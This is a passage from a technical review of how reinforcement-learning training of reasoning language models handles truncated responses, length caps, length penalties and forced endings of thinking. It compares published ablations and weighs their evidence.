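- With filtering for both networks, reward among finished responses rose while the share of truncated outputs approached 100%.
- With filtering for the actor only, the model earned the highest reward and truncated less, although truncation spiked and reward dropped near step 160.

Truncation also rose under joint filtering in a mathematics run with a cap of 8,192 tokens. But actor-only filtering was unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the programming experiment three times with different random starting points for the critic, two runs collapsed. None collapsed after they made two changes that make the critic less sensitive to noisy rewards. Most of the other ablations compare single runs, so the treatments could easily rank differently if the runs were repeated.

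### How the effect of filtering changes with the cap

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia compared filtering out truncated responses with giving them a negative reward, at four caps in turn. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. At 8K, about 30% of responses initially exceeded the cap, and filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and lowered accuracy at 32K. They argue that penalising truncated responses adds noise when the cap interrupts a lot of sound reasoning, and does less harm as the cap rises. They credit the penalty at 32K with making the model more concise.

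The problems got harder as the cap changed between stages, and each stage started from the best model of the previous one, which had been trained with filtering. The comparison at 32K therefore tests whether to stop filtering after three stages of it. A model trained with the penalty throughout might have behaved differently.

Liu and colleagues also tested both final models with the generation cap doubled. They used two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

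| Training at 32K | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without filtering | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With filtering | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without filtering | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The unfiltered model leads in all eight comparisons, but its lead in mathematics is small. Each AIME score averages 64 attempts per problem and has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has one of about 1.0. The leads of 1.2 points at 32K barely exceed that, and they shrink by at least half, to 0.6 and 0.3, when both models have the longer 64K limit. On LiveCodeBench v6 the lead stays at about 3 points, so finishing within the limit cannot explain it. This lead in coding is surprising because this stage trained only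 on mathematics.

Liu and colleagues contrast these results with DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter programming model from 2025. Its developers had suggested that filtering helps a model make use of longer limits at test time, such as 64K. The table contradicts this if it means that a filtered model will score higher than an unfiltered one at 64K, but it mostly fits the narrower claim that a filtered model gains more from a longer limit. Doubling the limit raised the filtered model's scores by 2.2, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points on the four tests, and the unfiltered model's by 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The filtered model may have gained more on three of the tests only because it had more unfinished responses to complete.

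In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study led from Alibaba, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend when they trained Qwen3-8B and its base version on mathematics with caps of 8K, 16K and 20K. Filtering helped substantially at 8K but much less at 20K. Compared with unfiltered models, the filtered ones wrote shorter responses at 8K and longer ones at 20K.

### Unfinished reasoning and endless repetition

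The Alibaba team attributes the trend to differences in what the cap cuts off. They searched backwards from the end of each truncated output for repeated text and classed the output as repetitive if it contained more than a set amount. More of the truncated outputs were repetitive at 20K than at 8K, where more were ordinary reasoning that had reached the cap. Filtering at 8K therefore prevents useful reasoning from being penalised, while filtering at 20K mostly removes text that should be penalised.

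In the instruction-tuned model, the share of truncated outputs that were repetitive grew during training without filtering and fell to a low, steady level with filtering. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba infer that filtering may help a model learn when to stop. The share alone cannot establish that, because filtering might also change the number of truncated outputs. If 10 responses in 100 hit the cap and 6 of them are loops, loops make up 60% of truncated outputs. If filtering then lets responses grow until 20 hit the cap, the same 6 loops make up only 30%, although the model loops just as often. At 20K, filtering did make responses longer, so counting loops per hundred responses would be more informative.

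The study also found that weaker models sometimes gave the right answer and then rambled until they reached the cap. The checker still gave these responses a reward of 1. With such a checker, training without filtering reinforces some truncated responses instead of penalizing them all. Filtering out truncated responses removes these rewards as well as the penalties. The results of comparing training with and without filtering therefore depend on whether the checker accepts answers in truncated responses.

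Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried to treat the two kinds of truncated output differently. They trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems, by default with a cap of 8K, and compared no masking, full masking and a conditional rule. The conditional rule sets a response's advantage to 0 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it reached the cap;
- it is correct or incomplete, rather than wrong;
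- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them;
- a random draw selects it, for example with a probability of 30%.

Full masking raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy then declined. When a smaller share of the eligible responses was masked, accuracy rose more slowly but peaked higher. The conditional rule was more stable than full masking or no masking. More masking also made responses grow faster and settle closer to the cap, as would be expected if truncation were not penalised. With 30% of the eligible responses masked, length grew about as fast as with full masking.

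These results support masking some truncated outputs and penalizing the rest, but they do not show that separating out repetition helps, because the conditional rule also masks fewer responses, which Li and colleagues found beneficial on its own. Taken literally, their test for repetition would also miss many loops. A 50-token phrase repeated forever does not line up with itself 128 tokens earlier, so the two blocks would differ and the rule could still mask the response.

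### When filtering leaves too little to learn from

Verma describes a run in which masking cut-off answers stopped the learning altogether. Most rollouts were legitimately long and routinely hit the cap, so masking them left too few in each group to compare. Most groups therefore contributed nothing to the update, and the cause wasn't visible in the training loss. Raising the cap fixed the problem. Verma recommends masking only when truncation is unusual.

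That advice seems to contradict the Nvidia results, where filtering helped most when truncation was most common. The two are consistent if moderate and severe truncation have different effects. Suppose each of eight rollouts hits the cap independently. If 30% are cut off on average, only about one group in 800 has fewer than two finished responses to compare. If 80% are cut off, about half of the groups do. In practice, truncation is uneven, so hard problems can reach 80% truncation while the average stays moderate. A model trained with filtering may then learn normally from easy problems but almost nothing from hard ones.

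Hugging Face's Open-R1 team, which was openly attempting to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, considered filtering essential to stability, especially when it reused each batch of rollouts for several updates. But the team then found that training rewards kept rising while scores on separate tests fell. It attributed the fall to a mismatch between training and test problems or to a difference in difficulty, and later reported that the fall went away when it increased the number of problems per batch from 32 to 128.

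kalomaze suspects the filter, because it removes more of the evidence about hard problems. kalomaze also disputes the batch-size explanation. In the published charts, as kalomaze reads them, one training set collapsed at a batch size of 64 and had not yet collapsed at 128. The other collapsed at 32, held at 64, and seemed to be heading for collapse at 128.

Open-R1 cannot settle the question, as kalomaze acknowledges, because too many other things could have caused the decline. The strongest test would be a matched run without the filter. The apparent success of larger batches doesn't rule out the filter as a cause, because masking reduces the number of responses that contribute to an update, and a larger batch partly makes up for that. He et al. gave a similar explanation for the weak results of Adv-Mask-Before.

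### Testing explanations for the disagreement

The ablations differ in several ways at once, so a side-by-side view helps to rule explanations in or out.

| Source | Starting model | Cap | Effect of masking truncated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 32B, base | 20K | 6 points higher on AIME 2024 |
| He and colleagues | 7B, distilled | 8K | No change in accuracy at 32K |
| Liu and colleagues at Nvidia | 7B, distilled | 8K | Clear gain |
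| Liu and colleagues at Nvidia | 7B, after three filtered stages | 32K | Small loss |
| Liu and colleagues at Alibaba | 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 8K | Substantial gain |
| Liu and colleagues at Alibaba | 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 20K | Little gain |
| Li and colleagues | 4B, instruction-tuned | 8K | Fast rise, then decline |
| Zhou and colleagues | 9B, fine-tuned | 32K | Higher reward if the critic still sees truncated outputs; near-total truncation if not |

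The share of truncated outputs explains the trend within the Nvidia runs, and probably within the Alibaba runs, because a higher cap cuts off fewer responses. It doesn't explain the differences between teams. He and colleagues had more truncation than the Nvidia team but saw no benefit, and *DAPO* reports a 6-point gain at about the same cap where the Alibaba team gained little.

The type of output cut off explains these results better than the amount, because a failing reward is appropriate for a loop but not for sound reasoning. This explanation fits both studies that varied the cap, where filtering became less useful as the cap rose. But only the Alibaba team classified truncated outputs, so applying the explanation to the other runs is a guess. A training report that gave separate truncation rates for loops and unfinished proofs, instead of one combined rate, would allow a direct test.

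The starting model seems to matter less. The Alibaba team found that filtering helped less at the higher cap for both kinds of model, and runs on distilled models support both sides of the dispute. The starting model can still determine when truncation becomes a problem. A distilled model that already writes 12,500 tokens hits an 8K cap on the first step, while a base model that starts with short answers may not reach its cap until training has lengthened them.

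Evaluation length explains part of the disagreement about which model is better. A tight test limit favours the model that has learned to finish its answers. The differences that He et al. found between their masking rules disappeared at 32K tokens, and the unfiltered Nvidia model's lead in mathematics shrank at 64K.

None of these explanations accounts for the conflict at 8K between He and colleagues, who found no benefit from filtering, and the Nvidia team, who found a clear one. Both teams started from 7-billion-parameter models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, cut off a substantial share of responses, averaged the loss over tokens, and tested at 32K. Their training problems differed, and the Nvidia team chose fairly easy ones for this stage, most of which DeepSeek-R1 could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A response that overran 8K on such a problem may have been needlessly long rather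 than unfinished, which would make it harder to explain why not penalising it helped.

The masking rule may also have differed. Two papers, by He and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, show that leaving truncated outputs out of the baseline can make truncation rise, while keeping them in preserves some incentive to finish. If a paper reports only that overlong responses were filtered, either rule could have been used. Chance is another possible explanation, because otherwise identical runs often diverged in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

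### Truncation rules in recent training runs

Developers who publish their training methods follow different rules for truncated outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe filtering them out as common in methods that, like GRPO, compare rollouts within a group. The three established PPO methods they used as baselines do no filtering. Their own method leaves truncated outputs out of the actor's training but uses them to train the critic.

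Other work from 2026 is just as divided. Yang and colleagues leave truncated outputs without a reward, Li and colleagues mask a random portion of the eligible ones, and Verma would mask them only in runs where truncation is rare.

Even with a higher cap, developers must choose how to treat cut-off answers. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with a cap of 128K tokens, far above the caps in the ablations. Their system generates each response in up to eight segments of 16K tokens and carries unfinished responses over to the next round. A response that still reaches 128K is cut off and stays in the training data. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% to 85.1%, but there was no comparison run that filtered out cut-off responses, so the gain does not show which treatment is better.

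Nvidia's practice has varied too. In its AceReason runs, Nvidia found almost no difference between filtering and penalizing at 24K, and the team recommended a penalty for the later stages of training. For Nemotron-Cascade, a family of reasoning models from December 2025, Nvidia nevertheless filtered overlong rollouts in the 24K mathematics stage. Zhou and colleagues report the same reason *DAPO* gave nine months earlier, that a penalty on unfinished reasoning is too noisy to learn from.

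## How tight limits and length penalties change accuracy

A developer chooses how long a model's responses can be and how to score the ones that are cut off. A tight cap shortens responses and reduces the compute needed for training. A length penalty also shortens responses that would never have reached the cap. In experiments that vary how strongly training limits length, mild limits often don't reduce accuracy and sometimes raise it, while strong limits lower it, mostly on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

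### Raising the cap in stages

Many developers start training under a short cap and raise it when accuracy levels off. The practice comes from DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that Luo, Tan and colleagues released in 2025. Crediting DeepScaleR for the idea, He and colleagues tested it by training the same 7-billion-parameter distilled model twice. One run used a 16K cap throughout, and the other used 8K for 540 steps and then 16K. Both ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, but the staged run saved about 100 hours over 1,000 steps because its early responses were shorter.

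The short cap didn't teach the model a lasting habit of brevity here. Response length and accuracy both began to rise as soon as the cap did, and the staged run caught up with the other run within about 500 steps. In the main run, the 8K stage more than halved response length at similar accuracy. The missing text may still have been useful, because the model was also learning to solve problems during those steps, and that gain may have offset a loss from shorter responses.

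Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found a larger benefit from starting at 8K. They varied the length of the 8K stage and then trained each model at 16K:

| Steps at 8K | AIME 2025 before the 16K stage | AIME 2025 after the 16K stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| 1,200 | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| 1,600 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| 2,300 | 46.8 | 54.8 |

The 8K stage lowered accuracy, but the models that went through it ended 3 to 5 points higher than the one that skipped it. In the first 600 steps at 8K, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 while accuracy fell. Accuracy then partly recovered, although responses did not return to their old length.

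Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to compress its reasoning under the short cap. It had been trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and these may be too long and complex for a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce well. A model that first learns a more compact style can use the extra room under a 16K cap for harder problems.

The gain could also have come from the 8K stage's problems, which were easier than those in the 16K stage, or from its additional training of at least 1,200 steps. A control run could use the same easy problems for the same number of steps with a 16K cap. If it also reached about 56.7 after the next stage, the easy problems or the extra training, rather than compression, would explain the gain. A second test could shorten the model's reasoning by other means, such as fine-tuning on condensed solutions, and then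 start training at the 16K cap.

The result from He and colleagues also counts against the compression hypothesis. Their starting model came from the same base model and had imitated the same teacher, so under that hypothesis it should have benefited too, but the staged run only matched the unstaged one. Only the cap differed between their runs, so their comparison is the better controlled of the two. It is also less precise, because they scored the runs with only eight attempts per problem. Staged caps reliably save computing time, but the evidence that they raise final accuracy is weaker.

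### How length penalties enter the reward

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the simplest length penalty, in which a correct response earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. The coefficient γ is small enough that even a long correct response earns more than a wrong one.

GRPO can undo that precaution. Suppose γ is 0.00001, so that correct responses of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens earn 0.96 and 0.92. In a group with two short correct responses, two long correct ones and four wrong ones, the correct responses have advantages of +1.04 and +0.96, so length hardly matters. If all eight responses are correct, half at each length, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ, so the penalty acts at full strength on problems that the model always solves, however small γ is.

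When every answer in a group is wrong, a length penalty that applies to wrong answers can reinforce the shortest ones, as the soft overlong penalty can. *DAPO*'s filter prevents this by discarding groups that are all right or all wrong, but it also removes the pressure to be brief on easy problems, where brevity is safest.

Most length penalties in published runs are more elaborate:

- RLOO-LP compares a correct response with the other correct responses to the same problem. It earns 1 − α × S(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds their average length, and S is the logistic function, which turns z into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 1, a correct response of average length earns 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.12. Wrong answers earn 0.
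- ALP, the Adaptive Length Penalty, subtracts β × length × (share of rollouts that are correct) from every response, and counts the share as at least one rollout. With β at 0.0001 and 16 rollouts, an extra 1,000 tokens costs 0.1 if all of them are correct and about 0.006 if one is.
- DRPO leaves the reward alone and gives each correct response a weight of exp((1 − length ÷ cap) ÷ λ). Shorter responses weigh more, but the update reinforces even the longest correct one.
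- The penalty for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks each response between the shortest in its group (r = 0) and the longest (r = 1). A correct response earns 1 + α(0.5 − r). A wrong one earns α(0.5 − r) if that is negative and 0 otherwise.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota compared RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO under matched conditions. They trained three small models with a 16K-token cap, which fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded at the start, and switched off *DAPO*'s soft penalty. They varied the strength of each length penalty to produce models that differed mainly in output length, and tested these on four sets of math problems with a 32K-token limit.

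In many of these sets, accuracy rises with average length, peaks, and then levels off or falls. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, the model scored 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also showed a peak on all four mathematics tests, whichever penalty shortened its responses, and on two programming tests.

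On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, both Qwen3 models kept improving as their responses got longer, rather than peaking. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other three tests, Qwen3-1.7B without a length penalty matched or slightly beat its best version with one.

Nohara and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model to rule out two simpler explanations. The 64K test described earlier showed that truncation does not explain the decline at long lengths. Too little training does not explain the low scores at short lengths. Short responses take less time to generate, so the heavily penalized models completed more training steps in the same number of hours, and they still did worse.

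GFPO, another method for shortening responses, samples extra responses and trains only on the shortest, in this case 8 out of 16. Average length rose instead, particularly late in training. Nohara and colleagues suggest that GFPO drops the long failures that would have taught the model not to ramble. This agrees with the masking experiments, in which truncation could rise when nothing penalized it.

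### Why longer responses can be less reliable

To explain the decline at long lengths, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and grouped the identical ones. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of samples that fall outside it. The following example is invented, with two problems and ten samples of each:

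| Typical response | Problem A | Problem B | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 right, 4 sharing one wrong answer, 3 scattered | 2 right, 3 sharing one wrong answer, 5 scattered | 25% | 0% | 65% |
| Medium | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 7 sharing one wrong answer | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Long | 6 right, 4 scattered | 5 right, 5 scattered | 55% | 100% | 45% |

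With long responses, the model's most likely answer is right on both problems, but a single attempt is slightly less likely to be right than with medium responses. In the real models, too, mode accuracy kept rising with length after ordinary accuracy had stalled or fallen. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues analyse most closely, leakage was lowest near the best length and higher at shorter and longer lengths. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage rose with length. A user who can run several attempts and take a majority vote may therefore prefer a model with longer responses than the model that is best for a single attempt.

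At short lengths, answers scatter more across attempts and the most common answer is more often wrong. Premature conclusions would produce this pattern, because guesses made from unfinished reasoning would vary. But a strong penalty might also interfere with learning, leaving a model that completes its reasoning but makes more mistakes in it. Some premature conclusions also produce no scatter, because the model jumps to the same tempting wrong answer every time. To distinguish premature conclusions from worse reasoning, researchers would need to make the model continue past the point where it stopped on its own and see whether its answers improve.

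### Training towards a target length

The length limit for earning a reward can be lower than the limit on generation. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with rollouts of up to 16K tokens but rewarded only correct answers of 4K or less. They tested the model under limits from 2K to 32K. They also trained versions with the Kimi penalty and with LASER, which adds a bonus for correct answers that meet the length target.

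Training went through two phases. In the first, the average rollout shrank quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, length stayed fairly steady while accuracy changed, and often recovered. A developer who stopped a run at the end of the first phase could therefore overestimate how much shorter rollouts reduce accuracy.

The ranking of the methods depends on the test limit. At 2K, the Kimi penalty did best because its responses fit within the limit. At 32K, its accuracy stagnated or collapsed, while LASER's dipped and then recovered. Judging by the formulas, this may be because LASER and the plain target stop rewarding brevity once a response is short enough. The Kimi penalty compares each response with the others in its group, so it keeps favouring the shortest, however short they all become.

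Rollouts could run past the target length, so overlong responses could still be checked for correctness. When Wu, Xu and colleagues left the correct overlong responses out of the loss instead of scoring them 0, accuracy rose and responses became longer. This supports the argument that penalizing sound reasoning for its length lowers accuracy. When they instead left out all the wrong responses, the only responses still penalized were correct but overlong. The model learned to favor short responses and stopped reasoning almost entirely.

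A 4K-token cap gave a better balance of accuracy and length than a 4K target with a 16K limit. This is surprising because the cap gives the trainer less information. Wu, Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the failures, which averaged about 4,000 tokens under the cap and 6,000 under the longer limit. When failures are longer relative to successes, the model is more likely to learn brevity as a goal in itself.

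The choice of training problems mattered even more. Training only on the easier problems, which the model initially solved in more than half of its eight attempts, matched training on the full set, even on AIME 2025. Training only on the harder ones made response length collapse and accuracy drop sharply. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, and GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. If those successes are also short, the update strongly reinforces short responses, including those that were right by luck.

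Wu, Xu and colleagues then applied their recommendations, easier problems and a cap close to the target, to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Responses to AIME 2025 problems became 23% to 47% shorter, and average accuracy held steady or rose for every model. The smallest model improved most, from 13.3% to 24.6%. However, three of the larger models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. The largest fell from 83.3% to 76.7% on this measure, a difference of two problems on the 30-problem test. The drop could be chance, or the models may have lost some of the longer explorations that occasionally succeed.

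### Using the link between length and correctness as a warning sign

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, propose tracking the correlation between response length and correctness during training to detect when compression begins to do harm. They calculate it across the responses to each problem and average it over the batch. They call a negative value overthinking, because the shorter responses to a problem tend to be the correct ones, and a positive value underthinking, because the longer ones do.

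In Wang and colleagues' runs with length penalties, the correlation started out negative and gradually moved towards zero. Stronger penalties made both response length and accuracy fall faster. They conclude that a penalty first removes redundant text, then starts removing useful reasoning as the redundancy runs out.

The correlation is a limited warning sign, since accuracy fell in these runs while it was still approaching zero, before it would have indicated underthinking. A negative value also doesn't prove that long responses contain waste. A model may write more because it is stuck on a problem, and stopping it earlier would not make it right. Truncation makes the correlation more negative, because every response that reaches the cap without an answer is both long and wrong. As responses shorten and fewer reach the cap, the correlation moves towards zero even if additional reasoning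 is as useful as before. Wang and colleagues note that a batch average cannot identify which response or step is redundant.

ICR, proposed as an alternative to a length penalty, gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group and leaves the reward unchanged. Over seven mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.7% with 5,133 tokens under ICR, compared with 70.6% and 5,998 tokens under plain GRPO. The Kimi penalty gave 64.4%, but it also shortened responses much further, to 3,967 tokens. It is fairer to compare it with a combination of ICR and a *DAPO*-style soft penalty, which scored 68.4% with 3,838 tokens. At about the same length, the choice of shortening method therefore made a difference of four points.

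### Which problems lose the most accuracy

Models usually lose more accuracy on harder tests when their responses get shorter. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, trained models of three sizes with caps of 8K and 4K and tested them all with a limit of 32K. The test limit left plenty of room, so a low score after training with the 4K cap reflects what the model learned.

| Model size | AIME 2024: before training | AIME 2024: 8K cap | AIME 2024: 4K cap | MATH-500: before training | MATH-500: 8K cap | MATH-500: 4K cap |
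|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| 32B | 72.4 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.5 |

The tighter cap lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points on AIME 2024 and by less than 1 point on MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems. High scores on MATH-500 leave less room for differences, but this explains only part of the gap, because the tighter cap increased the 32B model's errors by about 10% on MATH-500 and about 30% on AIME. The effect of training also depended on the starting model. Even under the 4K cap, training made the 1.5B model much better, but it made the 32B model worse.

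The experiments by Wang and colleagues show the same difference between easy and hard tests. With the Kimi penalty, Qwen3-4B scored 2.7 points lower than under plain GRPO on GSM8K, the grade-school set, and 18.1 points lower on AIME 2024. The loss also grew with the amount of shortening:

| Model | Reduction in AIME 2024 response length | Loss on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15% | 1.7 |
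| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 18.1 |

Three models are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. But their results suggest that one model keeping its accuracy is not enough to show that a penalty is safe, because that model may hardly have shortened its responses.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often each of three Qwen3 models solved them, then compared the accuracy of shorter and longer responses to the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the usual length of its correct responses. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or rarely solved. This is compatible with the large losses on AIME, because most of the models above answered correctly on between 25% and 75% of their attempts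 there.

These results favour penalties that become weaker on harder problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a soft penalty near the cap, like *DAPO*'s. For correct responses, it multiplies this penalty by the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, raised to a chosen power. If that power is 1, a correct response to a problem the model solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the penalty. Truncated outputs always receive the full penalty, so the allowance for hard problems does not teach the model to use up all its tokens without answering.

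### Removing repetition or removing checks

Whether shortening responses does harm depends partly on what text it removes, and some of the text in long responses is habit. Wu, Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a model already solved on every attempt. Such problems give GRPO no learning signal because every response scores the same, yet the responses to them grew longer during training. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new attempt, became more common on both easy and hard problems. They infer that the model learns to check its work on hard problems and then does so on all problems.

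Dynamic Outlier Truncation, a method for shortening responses, acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It cuts any response that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, then rescores it. The cut usually removes the final answer, so the response becomes the only failure in its group. In a group of 32, that gives it an advantage of about −5.6, which helps explain how the method could shorten responses generally while cutting fewer than 0.5% of them. The method needs groups of at least 11, because no response in a smaller group can exceed the average by more than three standard deviations.

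An ablation on the 1.5B model separates the effect on easy problems from the effect on hard ones:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts outliers only in all-correct groups | 52.2 | 5,151 |
| Cuts outliers in every group | 47.8 | 5,071 |
| Cuts no outliers | 51.5 | 6,879 |

Cutting unusually long responses on problems the model always solved saved a quarter of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Extending the cuts to the other problems saved almost no additional tokens and lowered accuracy by more than four points. Lowering the threshold to one or two standard deviations made training collapse even when the cuts applied only to the always-solved problems, so some of the model's reasoning is necessary even on problems it always solves.

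*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports a similar result with an adaptive length penalty. Training on mathematics problems taught its models to do less redundant checking and to stop once they had the right answer. Their responses also became shorter on other kinds of task, with little loss of accuracy.

Examples from Wu, Xu and colleagues show both kinds of shortening. A model trained with their recommended settings dropped filler such as "Hmm", stopped restating the problem, and wrote its calculations as compact formulas. The model trained only on hard problems stopped double-checking its work, and its accuracy collapsed. The examples show that a falling token count can come from very different changes in the text, but a few examples cannot establish how common each change was or that the missing checks caused the errors.

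A penalty on tokens can also break reasoning into more pieces without shortening it. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divided responses into segments at words that signal a new step. A 14-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty averaged about 27 segments per response. It averaged 52 when trained with O1-Pruner and 142 with LCPO, both of which base their penalties on token counts, and most of these segments were very short. On Omni-MATH, the hardest large test in the paper, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 40.4% with O1-Pruner and 42.4% with LCPO. Neither penalty shortened responses to those problems, and LCPO lengthened them from 5,131 tokens to 7,994.

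Song and colleagues penalized the number of segments instead, with the heaviest penalty on short ones. The average fell to 21 segments, responses on Omni-MATH became slightly shorter, and accuracy was 45.6%. With GRPO, their method scored 43.8%, which was lower than the model without a penalty (45.4%) but higher than both token-based penalties. When they put the heaviest penalty on long segments, the model shifted to ever shorter steps, and its accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed.

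## What models do when their thinking is stopped

Caps and length penalties change a model's weights so that it writes less on its own, while a forced ending stops its thinking from outside. Many models then keep reasoning in the final answer, so a count of thinking tokens misses it. When a prompt only asks for a faster answer, some models stop reasoning almost at once and make more mistakes.

### How a forced ending works

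Software that enforces a thinking budget typically goes through these steps:

1. It counts the tokens that the model writes after the thinking block opens.
2. When the count reaches the budget, it inserts the marker that closes the block, sometimes with a stop phrase in front of it.
3. The model continues from the altered text and writes its final answer.

The prompt does not have to mention the budget, so the model may have no warning. A model predicts each token from all the text before it, so it continues from the inserted words as if it had written them.

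Systems differ in how they end a model's thinking when it reaches its token budget. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes software that waits for the next line break so that the model can finish its sentence. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, the software closes the thinking block anyway, so a budget of 2,000 tokens can allow up to 2,500. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) forced thinking to end during training by inserting a phrase that begins "Okay, time is up", followed by the closing marker.

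*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of stopping a model's thinking. The first only closes the thinking block, so the model can still write some working before it answers. The second also starts the answer in the required format, for example by opening the box for a mathematical result, so the model has to fill it in immediately. Letting Qwen3-8B finish its paragraph first, instead of cutting the text at an arbitrary character, did not change the trends in accuracy or answer length on mathematics.

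### Budgets stated in the prompt

A developer can instead write the budget into the prompt and train the model to keep to it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and added an instruction to each training problem to think for a given number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers spread around the world, adopted the method for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The reward is:

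total reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.0003 in both projects. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer that misses by about 3,300 tokens gets no more reward than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer at the target earns 0.5, and one that is about 1,670 tokens shorter earns 1. Stopping that much sooner raises the expected reward even if it almost halves the chance of being right. Despite this incentive to stop early, L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same starting model trained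 under a 4K cap with no length targets.

Models follow a stated budget only approximately. On mathematics problems, L1's average response length came within about 3% of the target, but long and short responses cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On other kinds of task, the average was off by 20% to 40%. INTELLECT-2 did worse. It was trained with targets from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the length penalty fell only slowly, and the model had not learned to keep to its budget when the run ended. Prime Intellect tested it only with the longest target. Developers who need a firm limit therefore still need a cap or a forced ending in addition to the instruction.

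Training a model to meet a token budget seems to give better short answers than forcing it to stop. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with s1, a method that forces the thinking to end when it is too long and adds "Wait" when it is too short. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher. They suggest that L1 fits its reasoning to the space available, while s1 often cuts it off in the middle. But they applied s1 to a model trained with a 24K limit, which had not been trained to be brief. Testing forced endings on a model trained with short limits would separate the effect of that training from the effect of the stopping method.

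The L1 reward counts the whole response, so moving reasoning from the thinking block to the answer doesn't reduce the counted length. The ratio of thinking to answer tokens stayed fairly stable across budgets, and the shortest responses often gave only the result after the thinking block. But the reasoning changed, with words that signal self-correction and checking about half as frequent in 512-token responses as in 4,096-token ones.

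### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues studied models whose reasoning was interrupted without warning. They let each model finish reasoning about a problem, then gave it back the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that reasoning and closed the reasoning block. The cuts therefore fall at the same relative points whether a problem takes 1,000 tokens or 20,000. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, two years of AIME and LiveCodeBench. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Magistral Small.

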